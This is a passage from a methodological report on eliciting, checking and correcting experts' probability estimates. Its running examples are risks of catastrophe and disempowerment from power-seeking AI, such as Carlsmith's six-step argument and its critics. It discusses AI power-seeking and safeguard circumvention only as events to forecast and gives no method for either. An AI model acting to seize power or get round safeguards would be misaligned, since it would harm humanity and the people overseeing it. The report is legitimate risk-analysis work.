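| All six | 5.1% | 5.6% | Impossible |

Undoing a pull weight of 0.1 hardly changes the overall probability, because the four steps above 50% go up and the two below it go down. The pull weight can't be 0.2 for the last step, because undoing it would give a probability above 100%. Even if that step is capped at 100%, the overall probability only reaches 5.8%.

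In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10%. A change of mind about the most doubtful steps could easily explain an increase of that size, but hedging toward 50% can't. Raising both of the 40% figures to 56% would double the total.

Carlsmith didn't claim much precision for the original figure. Entering low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also regarded 5% as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two, because a power-seeking system could cause a catastrophe without meeting all six conditions.

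### The dispute over long chains

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of chains of conditional probabilities the "multiple stage fallacy". Kaufman quotes his argument and replies to it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky argues that people don't update enough on the assumption that earlier steps have happened, overlook other routes to the same outcome and favour middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look improbable. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump won.

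Soares (2021), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the argument to Carlsmith's chain in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at every step will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Soares found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% fell between those two figures. His own probabilities for the six steps were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%.

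#### Reluctance to give high probabilities

Carlsmith lists this bias himself, and an expert who shared Soares's beliefs would be vulnerable to it. If a tenth of each answer came from the default, her overall 69% would fall to 52%, and if a fifth did, it would fall to 38%. For it to fall to 5%, the default would have to make up about three quarters of each answer, compared with about half for the less certain participants in Enke and Graeber's experiments.

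Hedging alone also could not turn a belief of 90% into a reported 40%, because the formula never moves an answer past 50%. Carlsmith gave 40% both for the difficulty of building safe systems and for the disempowerment of humanity, while Soares gave 90% and 95%. Those two steps account for a factor of more than five in the thirteenfold gap between their overall probabilities. Either they disagree about AI, or Carlsmith made a mistake other than hedging when judging these steps.

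#### Failure to update on earlier steps

People who make that mistake may be failing to imagine how different the world would look after the earlier steps had happened. Soares argues that if the first surprising steps happen, they probably have a common cause, so the later steps should become much more likely.

Suppose six steps toward catastrophe all depend on whether institutions handle AI competently, which an expert considers a coin toss. Each step has a 90% probability if they are incompetent and 10% if they are competent. Each step therefore initially has a probability of 50%, and multiplying those figures gives 1.6%. The correct answer is 27%, because there is a 50% chance that institutions are incompetent and, if they are, a 53% chance that all six steps happen. The expert should have estimated each step given the earlier ones, which gives 50%, 82%, 89% and about 90% for each of the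 last three. Hedging those estimates toward 50% with a pull weight of 0.2 would still give 17%. In this example, failing to update on the earlier steps lowers the final estimate far more than hedging does.

Carlsmith agrees that correlations matter and recommends making the common cause a separate premise. In the example, the analyst would first ask about institutions, then calculate the chain once for each answer. But Carlsmith doubts that a common cause links all his steps, since how hard it is to make AI safe seems to have little to do with when it arrives or how well society responds.

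Updating on the success of earlier steps can also make later steps less likely. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten conditional probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, and got a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They acknowledged that a chain of ten is almost bound to produce a low number, but denied neglecting the conditions. If the earlier steps succeeded, they expected chip factories to expand much faster, which would make the later steps more likely. They also expected more regulation and a greater risk of war, which would make the later steps less likely.

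That fairly answers the claim that conditioning always favours the conclusion, but it doesn't show that they updated by the right amount. Kaufman had also used conditional probabilities in an earlier estimate of the chance that he could be revived if his body were frozen after death. He concedes that it is very hard to imagine several surprising events and fully absorb what they imply, and he considers this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

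#### Overlooked routes

Carlsmith also restated his argument in terms of survival, to check whether negative wording had affected his answers. Soares replied that this couldn't remove the bias he was worried about, because humanity still survived in the restated version if any one step failed. He suggested trying a chain in which survival requires every step. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at 22.5%.

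Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival requires all three. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If humanity had even a 30% chance of surviving when one or more of them was missing, the total would be about 46%. He also thinks that nearly every story of AI catastrophe passes through most of his six steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend their chain similarly, saying they chose steps generic enough to cover different technical paths.

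In a more recent review, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five steps and put the chance of extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI at 2.6%. Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute as Soares, objected that the chain left out people misusing AI that obeys them and the gradual loss of human influence through competition. The blogger had counted misuse separately, at 8%. The omissions therefore matter only if a reader takes 2.6% as the total risk from AI rather than the risk from misaligned systems.

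#### Choosing the number of steps

If an expert's answers are coherent, splitting a step doesn't change the result. For example, an 81% step can be split into two 90% steps, which multiply to 81%. But an expert whose answers are pulled toward 50% with a weight of 0.2 reports 75% for the single step and 82% for each of the two, which multiply to 67%. Under the pull-weight formula, splitting a step in a chain always lowers the computed probability. Yudkowsky is right that a sceptic could exploit this.

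But a lower answer can also be more accurate. If the expert believes 1%, she reports 10.8% when asked directly. If she splits the event into two steps of 10%, she reports 18% for each, and the product is 3.2%. This is still too high, but much closer to what she believes. Carlsmith also argues that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. He thinks some predictions really are long conjunctions, such as winning the lottery and, shortly afterward, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you.

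He also tried a three-step version of his argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. If the original result had been low because of the number of steps, the shorter version should have given a higher one. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because he already knew the first answer and had tried to keep his probabilities consistent. Soares's own estimates fell from 77% in three steps to 69% in six, and he took the drop as a sign that he had committed the fallacy too.

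In a more extreme example from Harms, someone divides the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each, which implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century. If the person really believes 99.9% a year, the century's risk is 10%, and a pull weight of only 0.02 raises that to 67%. Here the long chain leads to survival, so hedging makes extinction look more likely.

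Correcting for a pull toward 50% with the same weight of 0.1 at each step lowers Bentham's Bulldog's estimate from 2.6% to 2.4% and leaves Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's at about 0.4%. Such a pull would not have lowered either estimate much, so an analyst who suspects they are too low should first check the chains' conditions and omitted routes.

### Does decomposition improve accuracy?

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Denniston and Gordon gave 151 people either a whole problem or the same problem broken into parts. People made better judgements when the problem was broken up, especially on problems that people knew little about.

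In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two earlier studies to look more closely at multiplication. Breaking up the problem improved accuracy for nine quantities that were extreme and uncertain, but not for six others. This is encouraging for risk analysts, because a small probability of catastrophe is also extreme and uncertain. But the main objection to long chains is that experts must imagine that a series of surprising events has already happened. Estimating a quantity doesn't require this, so the study doesn't answer that objection.

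The best direct evidence on probabilities comes from Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by giving conditional probabilities that the researchers then combined. The combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The method seems to have worked by reducing random error and making answers less extreme, but less extreme answers would not help a panel whose answers are already too close to 50%.

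Whether random error shrinks also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. Independent errors partly cancel in a weighted average but build up in a product. If each of six steps is typically off by 10% of its value, the product will typically be off by about 25%, which is still an improvement if the expert's direct answer would be off by more. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a general expression for this comparison, in which the benefit of decomposition depends on the characteristics of the separate judgements.

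Kaufman defends multiplying conditional probabilities by arguing that businesses routinely multiply estimates for each stage between a customer's first visit and a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But businesses can count how many customers complete each stage and correct their estimates, which nobody can do for the disempowerment of humanity.

*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* argues that existing studies mostly test something other than multiplying probabilities for yes-or-no forecasts. It also cites a warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar or harder to think about than the whole, or if there are so many that people tire. Both problems are plausible for a panel on AI, where step five may require an expert to imagine a world in which AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage. The review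 suggests that about four dedicated forecasters could test the method in a small experiment. The experiment would have to use events that resolve soon, and would preferably give some people the whole question and others the steps, so that nobody could adjust one answer to match the other.

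## Testing a panel for these distortions

An analyst can look for distortions in the answers she already has, give different experts different forms, or ask questions whose answers she can check. Examining the existing answers is a sensible first step because it takes none of the experts' time.

### The pile at 50% and the spread

The quickest check is to count the answers at exactly 50% and compare that with the counts at other round numbers, such as 40% and 60%. The comparison should be with round numbers because people favor them; about 55% of the answers in Costello and Watts's experiments were multiples of five. An excess at 50% suggests that some experts meant "I don't know", and asking each expert whether they did takes about a minute. The count misses experts who know just as little but write "10%", and those who hedge from 5% to 9.5%.

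The analyst can also compare an expert's answers to questions that should have different answers. Hedging narrows the spread of these answers, but the analyst doesn't know how wide the spread would be without it. A narrow spread is clear evidence of hedging only when it is close to zero, as with the ransomware expert who gave the same estimate for all five tasks of increasing difficulty, or when the expert's written reasons imply a wider one.

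### Coherence checks that hedging passes

Many forms ask for the probability of an event and of its opposite, and check that the two add up to 100%. This finds slips and misunderstandings but not a pull toward 50%, which leaves the total unchanged:

[(1−α)θ + α/2] + [(1−α)(1−θ) + α/2] = 1

An expert who answered 50% to every question would pass this check and Costello and Watts's four-part addition check. But she would fail checks with unequal numbers of added and subtracted terms. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that her failures would resemble those of ordinary people.

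### A check that can catch hedging

The law of total probability is the rule that combined the three answers about deployment and catastrophe at the start of the report. To use it as a test, the analyst asks for P(B) directly as well, preferably on another day so that the expert doesn't calculate it from her other answers. If she pulls all four answers toward 50% with the same weight, the P(B) computed from her table will differ from the one she reports:

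computed P(B) − reported P(B) = α(1−α) × (P(B|A) − P(B|not A)) × (1/2 − P(A))

The probabilities on the right are the ones she holds. Suppose she believes that P(B|A) is 90%, P(B|not A) is 10% and P(A) is 10%, which makes P(B) 18%. If α is 0.2, she reports 82%, 18% and 18% for the table, and 24.4% for P(B). The table implies that P(B) is 29.5%, about five points higher than she reports.

The analyst can calculate the pull weight, α, from the reported answers alone. She divides the gap by the difference between the two reported conditional answers, then by the distance of the reported P(A) from 50%. The result equals α/(1−α). Here it is 0.0512 / (0.64 × 0.32) = 0.25, so α is 0.2.

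The test requires one extra question per table, but it can miss hedging. The gap vanishes when P(A) is 50%, however much the expert hedges. It also vanishes when α is 1, because an expert who always answers 50% is consistent. Rounding can also change the gap, which would be seven points instead of five if the expert rounded each answer to the nearest five points.

The test's most serious weakness is that it can miss hedging about catastrophes. With α at 0.1, the expert who believed 80%, 5% and 1% would report a P(B) of 8.8%, and her table would imply 8.7%. Hedging has doubled her answer, but the two figures differ by only 0.1 percentage points because the two conditional probabilities are so close together. The analyst should therefore run the test on a different pair of events, with a rare A that makes B much more likely, though α may not be the same for catastrophes.

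Whether the gap appears depends on why answers drift. In Costello and Watts's memory model, errors in the conditional answers offset errors in the probabilities that multiply them, so the average gap is zero. The rival Bayesian Sampler treats conditional answers like any others, so it predicts a gap. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) compared the two theories by asking 59 people about English weather and running four checks that combine ordinary and conditional probabilities. For "icy" and "frosty", which are rare and usually occur together, all four checks were above zero. For "normal" and "typical", which are common and occur together, three of the four were below zero. When another 84 people judged weakly related pairs such as "cold" and "rainy", the results were close to zero. The formula predicts both the positive and negative signs and the results near zero.

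### Splitting one event in two

A simpler check is to ask experts for the probability of A, of "A and B", and of "A and not B". The last two should add up to the first. A pull toward 50% makes their sum too high by α/2, whatever the events are, so this check works for rare events too. Suppose an expert believes that a catastrophe has a 5% probability, with 2% for one that starts with a cyberattack and 3% for one that doesn't. If α is 0.1, she reports 9.5%, 6.8% and 7.7%. The last two add up to 14.5%, which is five percentage points more than the first.

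Costello and Watts gave such questions to 66 students and found an average excess of 25 points, which would mean a pull weight of about 0.5. But support theory also predicts an excess, so the check can show that the parts are inflated but not which process is responsible.

One contradiction from one expert is weak evidence of bias, because the students' excess varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 points. With that much variation, an analyst would need about 66 independent sets of three answers to reliably detect an average excess of ten points. Ten experts could provide them by answering seven sets each. At two minutes a question, the 21 questions would take each expert about 40 minutes.

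Asking the same questions in different words can show whether a contradiction is lasting or accidental. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven language models against the law of total probability, asking some questions in three wordings and subtracting the variation that the rewording caused. Two models violated the law by the same average amount, 0.26 in log-odds, but the part that persisted across wordings was 0.28 for one and 0.11 for the other. Averaging several answers would mostly fix the second model's contradictions but not the first's. The models saw each question separately, but human experts remember their earlier answers, so an analyst would have to space the repetitions out.

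Larger gaps also went with larger errors in every model (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Some of this is unavoidable, since two answers that disagree can't both be right. Potash found that the direct answer was usually the worse one for one model, while the answer computed from the parts was usually worse for two others. An analyst who finds a gap therefore shouldn't assume the table is more accurate than the direct answer.

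### Giving different experts different forms

Coherence checks compare an expert's answers with each other. To find out whether a label, a list or a number shifted the whole panel's answers, the analyst has to prepare two versions of the form and assign them to experts at random. This takes no extra time from any expert, but only half the panel answers each version.

To test labels, the analyst asks one group of experts how likely a system is to complete at least one of the tasks it failed before release, and another group how likely it is to complete none of them. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, as they did when medical students judged survival or death. A pull toward 50% wouldn't change that total, so a different total is evidence that the wording affected the answers. To test a loaded name such as "deceptive", the analyst can give one group that name and the other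 a neutral one, with the same definition. Because both tests compare averages, neither will detect a label that raises some experts' answers and lowers others' by the same amount.

A test for partition dependence should use two lists of outcomes with defaults that are far apart. If one group chooses between "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", and the other sees catastrophe beside nine harmless outcomes, the defaults for catastrophe are 50% and 10%. A pull weight of 0.1 would separate the groups' estimates by four percentage points. The test does not detect the bias in experts who bring their own list of possibilities.

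To test for anchoring, the analyst could show one group a practice question with an answer of 1% and the other group one with an answer of 20%. If the groups' later estimates differ by four points, the anchor has had about a fifth of its possible effect, because the two anchors are 19 points apart. This test measures how easily the panel is swayed. Measuring how far a baseline in the briefing has already swayed it would require one group to answer without seeing that baseline. Because a planted anchor also distorts real answers, the analyst should use it only on a question that doesn't enter the model, and tell the experts about it afterwards.

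### Why ten experts are too few

The number of experts required depends on how much their answers vary for other reasons. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs about 16 × (standard deviation / shift)² people. For a shift of ten points:

| Standard deviation of the answers | Experts in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 | 32 |
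| 20 points | 64 | 128 |
| 30 points | 144 | 288 |

Twenty points is a reasonable guess for moderate probabilities. If the three estimates behind the students' 29-point figure varied equally and independently, each would have had a standard deviation of about 17 points. Students judging the weather are a poor guide to AI experts, who may well disagree more.

A panel of ten has five experts in each group. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of almost 13 points, which is larger than the ten-point shift the analyst is looking for. She would have about one chance in nine of detecting that shift. Only a difference of 29 points or more would be statistically significant, so a significant result would exaggerate the shift almost threefold. If she finds no significant difference, she has learned almost nothing about whether the form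 is neutral.

She can get more from ten experts by asking each of them 20 side questions, half in each version, and swapping the versions between experts. The standard error then falls to about three points, provided the errors on different questions are largely independent. This takes each expert another 40 minutes. Alternatively, she can test the form on 130 people outside the panel, such as graduate students in the field. They may be easier to sway than the experts, but a form that doesn't shift their answers is probably safe.

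For rare events, where percentage points are misleading, the analyst should do these calculations in log-odds.

### Cooke's classical model

Unlike the tests so far, the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s, checks whether an expert's probabilities are any good. It uses calibration questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon, and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

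These values divide the possibilities into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the intervals should contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Writing p for these expected shares, s for the actual shares and M for the number of questions, the analyst calculates

2M × Σ s ln(s/p)

and looks up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that large by chance. That probability is the calibration score. With ten questions, an expert whose intervals contain one, four, four and one of the true answers scores 0.83, the highest score possible. With three, two, two and three, she scores about 0.002.

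A second score, for informativeness, rewards ranges that are narrow compared with the span of the whole panel's answers. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff may get zero weight.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading much into small differences in calibration. In their example, two experts gave identical ranges, but one also gave four medians that matched the true answers exactly. The expert with the exact matches scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because of how the method counts such matches.

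The method is also poor at detecting excessive caution. An expert whose ranges are so wide that they contain the true answer ten times out of ten, with half of the answers on each side of her median, still gets an acceptable score of 0.55. Her score would fall below 0.05 only after nearly 40 such questions in a row. The information score does penalise her wide ranges, but it would equally penalise an expert who was rightly unsure.

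### Does performance carry over?

Most experts do badly on calibration questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions, and about three quarters of the experts scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy. Colson and Cooke had earlier found, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate.

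Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from 80% of the calibration questions in each study and tested them on the rest. The weighted panel had a better combined score than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges. The weighted panels did worse on calibration alone, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted ones, so a regulator most worried about false precision has less reason to prefer the weights.

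They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members a thousand times. If luck alone explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others on similar questions within the same study.

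Tests of weighting experts by their answers to calibration questions are weaker evidence for any particular set of weights than for the method. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, the researchers recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method and not a specific combination of experts.

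Hanea, Nane and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Judgement in Risk and Decision Analysis*, distinguish experts who advise an outside decision-maker from a group that is jointly responsible for the decision. Members of such a group may reasonably insist on an equal say as a matter of principle, but a panel that advises a regulator on AI has less claim to one.

The biggest difficulty for AI risk models is choosing calibration questions of the right type. Hanea and Nane advise asking them in exactly the same format as the real questions, because skill at one task may not transfer to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Estimating a conditional probability means judging dependence, so weighting experts by how well they give ranges could favour the wrong ones.

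### Calibration questions for AI catastrophe

The best calibration questions are predictions in the experts' own field that resolve soon after the elicitation. Unpublished past results from the same field and predictions from a neighbouring one are next best. Hanea and Nane describe a study of a parasite in a species of oyster it had only recently infected. Because the analysts had no data on that combination, they asked calibration questions about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

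A panel on AI catastrophe could answer questions like these:

- If a developer releases a model within the next three months, how likely is it that outside researchers will publish a way around its safeguards within 30 days?
- In a safety test that a laboratory has run but not published, how likely is it that the model completed a given task?
- If a company reports a security incident involving an AI agent, how likely is it that the company's own monitoring detected it first?

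All three questions are yes-or-no, and two are conditional, like the questions in a risk model. A conditional question counts only if its condition comes true, so the analyst has to write more of them than she needs.

Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions for a panel with up to 35 real questions, and a workshop of at least a day. That advice is for experts who give ranges, and they note that probabilities of events require many more calibration questions. Suppose an expert reports 18% for events that she believes, correctly, have a 10% probability. Distinguishing those two rates reliably would take about 160 resolved events. Pooling ten experts doesn't solve this if they all judge the same 16 events, since there are still only 16 outcomes.

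Near-term calibration questions can measure how an expert uses the probability scale, and those habits plausibly carry over to questions about catastrophe. They are less informative about whether the expert understands how a catastrophe would happen. They may not even measure the same caution, because an expert who is wrong about a safety test faces little of the blame that might follow a wrong answer about human extinction. These questions are therefore better for identifying experts whose probabilities deserve little trust than for showing that the other experts are reliable.

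### Matching patterns to causes

Most patterns have more than one possible cause, so the last column gives a check that would help separate them.

| Pattern in the answers | Likely causes | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Many answers at exactly 50%, few at 40% or 60% | "I don't know" | Ask whether the two outcomes are equally likely or the expert is unsure |
| The same answer to questions that should differ | Fatigue, copying or a real belief | Repeat two of them in a different order and ask for reasons |
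| An event and its opposite don't add up to 100% | A slip or an unclear description; not a simple pull toward 50% | Ask the expert to describe both outcomes |
| The parts of an event add up to more than the whole | Pull toward 50%, or the effect of naming the parts | Use the law of total probability on strongly linked events |
| The computed P(B) is too high when A is rare and too low when A is common, with B likelier if A happens | Pull toward 50% | Repeat with P(A) near 50%, where the gap should disappear |
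| Contradictions change direction when the wording changes | Random error | Average several answers |
| Groups with different names for one event disagree | Label framing | Ask each group what it took the name to mean |
| Answers follow the number of alternatives listed | Partition dependence | Ask which outcomes the experts had in mind |
| Answers follow a number shown beforehand | Anchoring, or reasonable use of information | Show another group a number that is visibly random |
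| Named answers are safer than anonymous ones | Deliberate caution | Ask which mistake would be more embarrassing |
| Events given 20% happen 10% of the time | Hedging, random error or limited knowledge | Repeat some questions, and compare named with anonymous answers |

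## Correcting the answers

An analyst who finds a distortion can correct the answers with a formula or go back to the experts. Every formula has at least one parameter, such as the pull weight, and a poor estimate of it can distort the answers more than the original bias did.

The analyst also has to choose a target for the correction. Some formulas are designed to recover the probability an expert believes, and others to match how often events happen. These aims can conflict. If an expert believes 1% but reports 5%, and the true frequency is 6%, fully undoing the hedging moves the estimate from 5% to 1%, further from the true frequency.

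### Comparing two forms

Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, estimates the pull by randomly varying how a form divides the possibilities. Average beliefs should be the same under both versions, so any difference between the average answers should come from the defaults:

α = difference between average answers / difference between defaults

θ = (r − αd) / (1 − α)

The second line is the pull-weight formula solved for the held probability, which Zihlmann calls the inferred belief. Suppose a panel's answers for an AI catastrophe average 9.5% on a yes-or-no form and 5.5% on a form that also lists nine harmless outcomes. The defaults are 50% and 10%, so α is the 4-point difference between the answers divided by the 40-point difference between the defaults, or 0.1. The inferred belief is then (9.5% − 0.1 × 50%) / 0.9 = 5%.

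Zihlmann applied the method to four sets of data. In the first, a computer chose an urn, and the forms showed the alternative to urn A as either one urn or two. In the second, people in a laboratory were asked whether they would rank first in a group of four. In the third, members of a Swiss betting pool judged four matches at the 2022 football World Cup, with a pair of outcomes, such as "France wins" and "draw", shown on one line or two. The fourth came from a German central bank survey that divided possible inflation rates into 10 or 14 ranges.

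| Event | People | Defaults | Average answers | Pull weight | Inferred belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The computer chose urn A | 104 | 33% / 50% | 45.6% / 50.0% | 0.26 | 50% |
| The person ranks first of four | 101 | 25% / 50% | 21.6% / 37.7% | 0.64 | 15.5% |
| Either of two match outcomes happens | 415 | 50% / 67% | 54.1% / 61.6% | 0.45 | 57% |
| Inflation is between −2% and 2% | 2,477 | 20% / 43% | 5.7% / 8.7% | 0.13 | 3.5% |

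In the self-ranking case, one person in each group of four ranks first, so a group with accurate beliefs would average 25%. The yes-or-no answers averaged 38%, which suggests that people were overconfident. When people divided 100% among the four ranks, their average for first place was 22%, which was not significantly different from 25%. The 16-point gap between the two averages is 64% of the distance between the defaults, so α is about 0.64. Removing that share of the default from the rounded averages gives 17%, or 15.5% without rounding, so people now appear underconfident.

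The calculation chooses α to make the inferred averages from the two forms agree, so their agreement doesn't support the method. The method assumes that α is the same on both forms, and this assumption needs testing. Without it, any average belief from 0% to 21.6% would fit the self-ranking data. A belief of 20%, for example, would produce both averages if the pull weight were 0.59 on the yes-or-no form and 0.32 on the longer form. The longer form also reminds people of second, third and fourth place, which could change their beliefs as well as the default.

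Zihlmann tested the assumption by asking people for their most likely rank and comparing it with their probabilities. The relationship did not differ significantly between the two forms, and a similar test on the bettors gave the same result. This is mildly reassuring, although a sample of 101 could easily miss a difference large enough to matter. Zihlmann also points out that 15.8% of people named first place as their most likely rank, close to the inferred belief of 15.5%, but the share of people who name a rank is not the same as the average probability they give it. If everyone thought first place slightly less likely than second, nobody would name it, even if its average probability were 24%.

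Predictions improved somewhat after correction. In the urn experiment, about 80% of the inferred beliefs were at least as close to the correct probability as the raw answers were, but the average error was not significantly smaller. The bettors' average error on the match results fell from 39 to 34 percentage points, but their average squared error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, did not change. Correction moves answers away from the default, so it makes answers on the wrong side of the default worse. The corrected inflation forecasts were more accurate than the raw ones, but inflation a year later was 6.4%, so almost any method that lowered the probability of −2% to 2% would have improved on the raw forecasts.

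The method is unreliable for individual answers. With α at 0.64, it would turn any answer below 32% on the yes-or-no form into a negative probability. Even when α is small, the corrected probability of a rare event depends heavily on α's exact value. A reported 9.5% becomes 7.4% if α is 0.05, 5% if it is 0.1, and 2.4% if it is 0.15. A panel of ten can't estimate α that precisely. If its answers vary as much as the previous section assumed, the standard error of α would be about 0.3, even with forms that have defaults of 50% and 10%.

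A pull weight borrowed from another group may also be wrong. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* found that partition dependence shrinks as people know more about the topic, so a weight measured on the public would probably overcorrect experts' answers.

### Subtracting one answer from another

If the pull adds the same amount to two answers, it disappears when the analyst subtracts one from the other. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) starts from a model much like the pull-weight formula, which mixes an expert's support for an event with an even split over the alternatives. The model implies that the answer for "A or B" minus the answer for B should be the same whichever B the analyst chooses, as long as A and B can't both happen and other outcomes remain possible. This property is called interior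 additivity.

The expert in the previous section reported 9.5% for a catastrophe, 6.8% for one that starts with a cyberattack and 7.7% for one that doesn't. The analyst can correct these answers in three steps.

1. Subtract each part from the whole. This gives 9.5 − 7.7 = 1.8% for a catastrophe that starts with a cyberattack and 9.5 − 6.8 = 2.7% for one that doesn't.
2. Do the same for "no catastrophe". The expert's answer for "no catastrophe, or one that starts with a cyberattack" should be 100 − 7.7 = 92.3%, and subtracting 6.8 leaves 85.5%.
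3. Add the three results, which come to 90%, and divide each by that total. The corrected probabilities are 2%, 3% and 95%, exactly what she believes.

This works for a single expert without a second form, but all her answers must have the same default and pull weight. It is also sensitive to small errors. If she had rounded to 10%, 5% and 10%, the corrected figures would be 0% for a catastrophe that starts with a cyberattack and 5.6% for one that doesn't. The total is still reasonable, but the split between the two is not.

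The correction can also make the estimate worse if the parts are inflated for another reason. Suppose the expert correctly reports 5% for the whole, but naming the parts leads her to report 4% and 5% for them. The same steps would then reduce the probability of catastrophe to 1.1%. Before applying the correction, the analyst should look for evidence of a pull toward 50% elsewhere, for example by checking whether her answers satisfy the law of total probability.

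Earlier answers in an online questionnaire can also act as anchors. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, extend the formula to include two such anchors, x and y:

r = (1 − α − β − γ)θ + αd + βx + γy

Suppose an expert believes a probability is 5%, and her answer gives a weight of 0.8 to that belief, 0.1 to the default of 50% and 0.1 to a previous answer of 20%. She then reports 4 + 5 + 2 = 11%. Correcting only for the default would give 6.7%, while correcting for both gives 5%. To estimate the two biasing weights separately, the analyst has to vary the order of the questions as well as the list of alternatives, which is practical for a large survey but not for a panel of ten.

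### Redistributing excess 50s

People answer 50% too often when a form gives them a blank space for the number. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, propose two ways to correct such data. Both estimate how many people would have answered 50% on a printed scale, then redistribute the excess. The researchers validated the methods on some of their own earlier data before applying them to expert judgements on groundwater pollution.

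Suppose 20 of 100 experts say 50% and the other 80 average 10%. The overall average is 18%. If the analyst estimates that only eight experts would have said 50% on a printed scale, and redistributes the other twelve answers among the values other than 50% in proportion to how often experts gave each one, the average falls to 13.2%.

This assumes that the twelve experts would otherwise have answered like their colleagues. The procedure also can't identify the twelve, so it can improve a distribution of many answers but not a table completed by two experts. If the experts are still available, asking them what they meant is better. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) did this with 1,020 people in *Measuring risk perceptions*.

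### Changing the slope and the level

Recalibration in log-odds has two parameters, a slope (a) and an intercept (b):

corrected log-odds = b + a × reported log-odds

A slope a above 1 moves answers away from 50%, and a slope below 1 moves them toward it. The intercept b raises or lowers all the answers. When b is zero, the formula is equivalent to t = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1−p)ᵃ), where p is the reported probability and t the corrected one.

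For example, 9.5% has log-odds of −2.25. Multiplying by a slope of 1.3 gives −2.93, which is a probability of 5.1%. Correcting for a pull weight of 0.1 gives almost the same result, but the two formulas give different results for rarer events.

| Reported | Corrected with α = 0.1 | Corrected with a = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.3% | 0.6% |
| 9.5% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 94.6% |

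The log-odds formula always gives a probability between 0 and 1, which is useful but doesn't make the correction accurate. An analyst who can check only moderate probabilities can't tell which formula will work for rare events.

If the outcomes are known, the analyst can choose the slope that fits them best. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, did this for the underconfident Canadian forecasts described earlier, trying slopes from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1. A slope of 2.2 worked best, reducing the typical distance between the forecasts and the observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. A simpler version, which moved each forecast to another point on the analysts' existing scale, reduced it to 4.6 points.

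Mandel and Barnes chose and tested the slope on the same forecasts, so it would probably do less well on new ones. They also left out conditional forecasts, and the events they kept were split fairly evenly between those that happened and those that didn't, so the slope is a poor choice for conditional probabilities of catastrophe. It turns 10% into 0.8%, and the simpler version rounds that to zero, which would remove a serious risk from the model. They advise other intelligence organisations to study their own forecasts before making them more extreme.

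A slope can't fix answers that are all too high or all too low. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, investigators put the probability that their trials would finish on time at 72% on average, but only 13% of the trials did. A slope of 2 would raise a forecast of 72% to 87%, while an intercept of −2.8 would lower it to about 13%. AI experts could have a similar bias in either direction, and without outcomes the analyst has no good way to choose the intercept.

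### Extremising a group average

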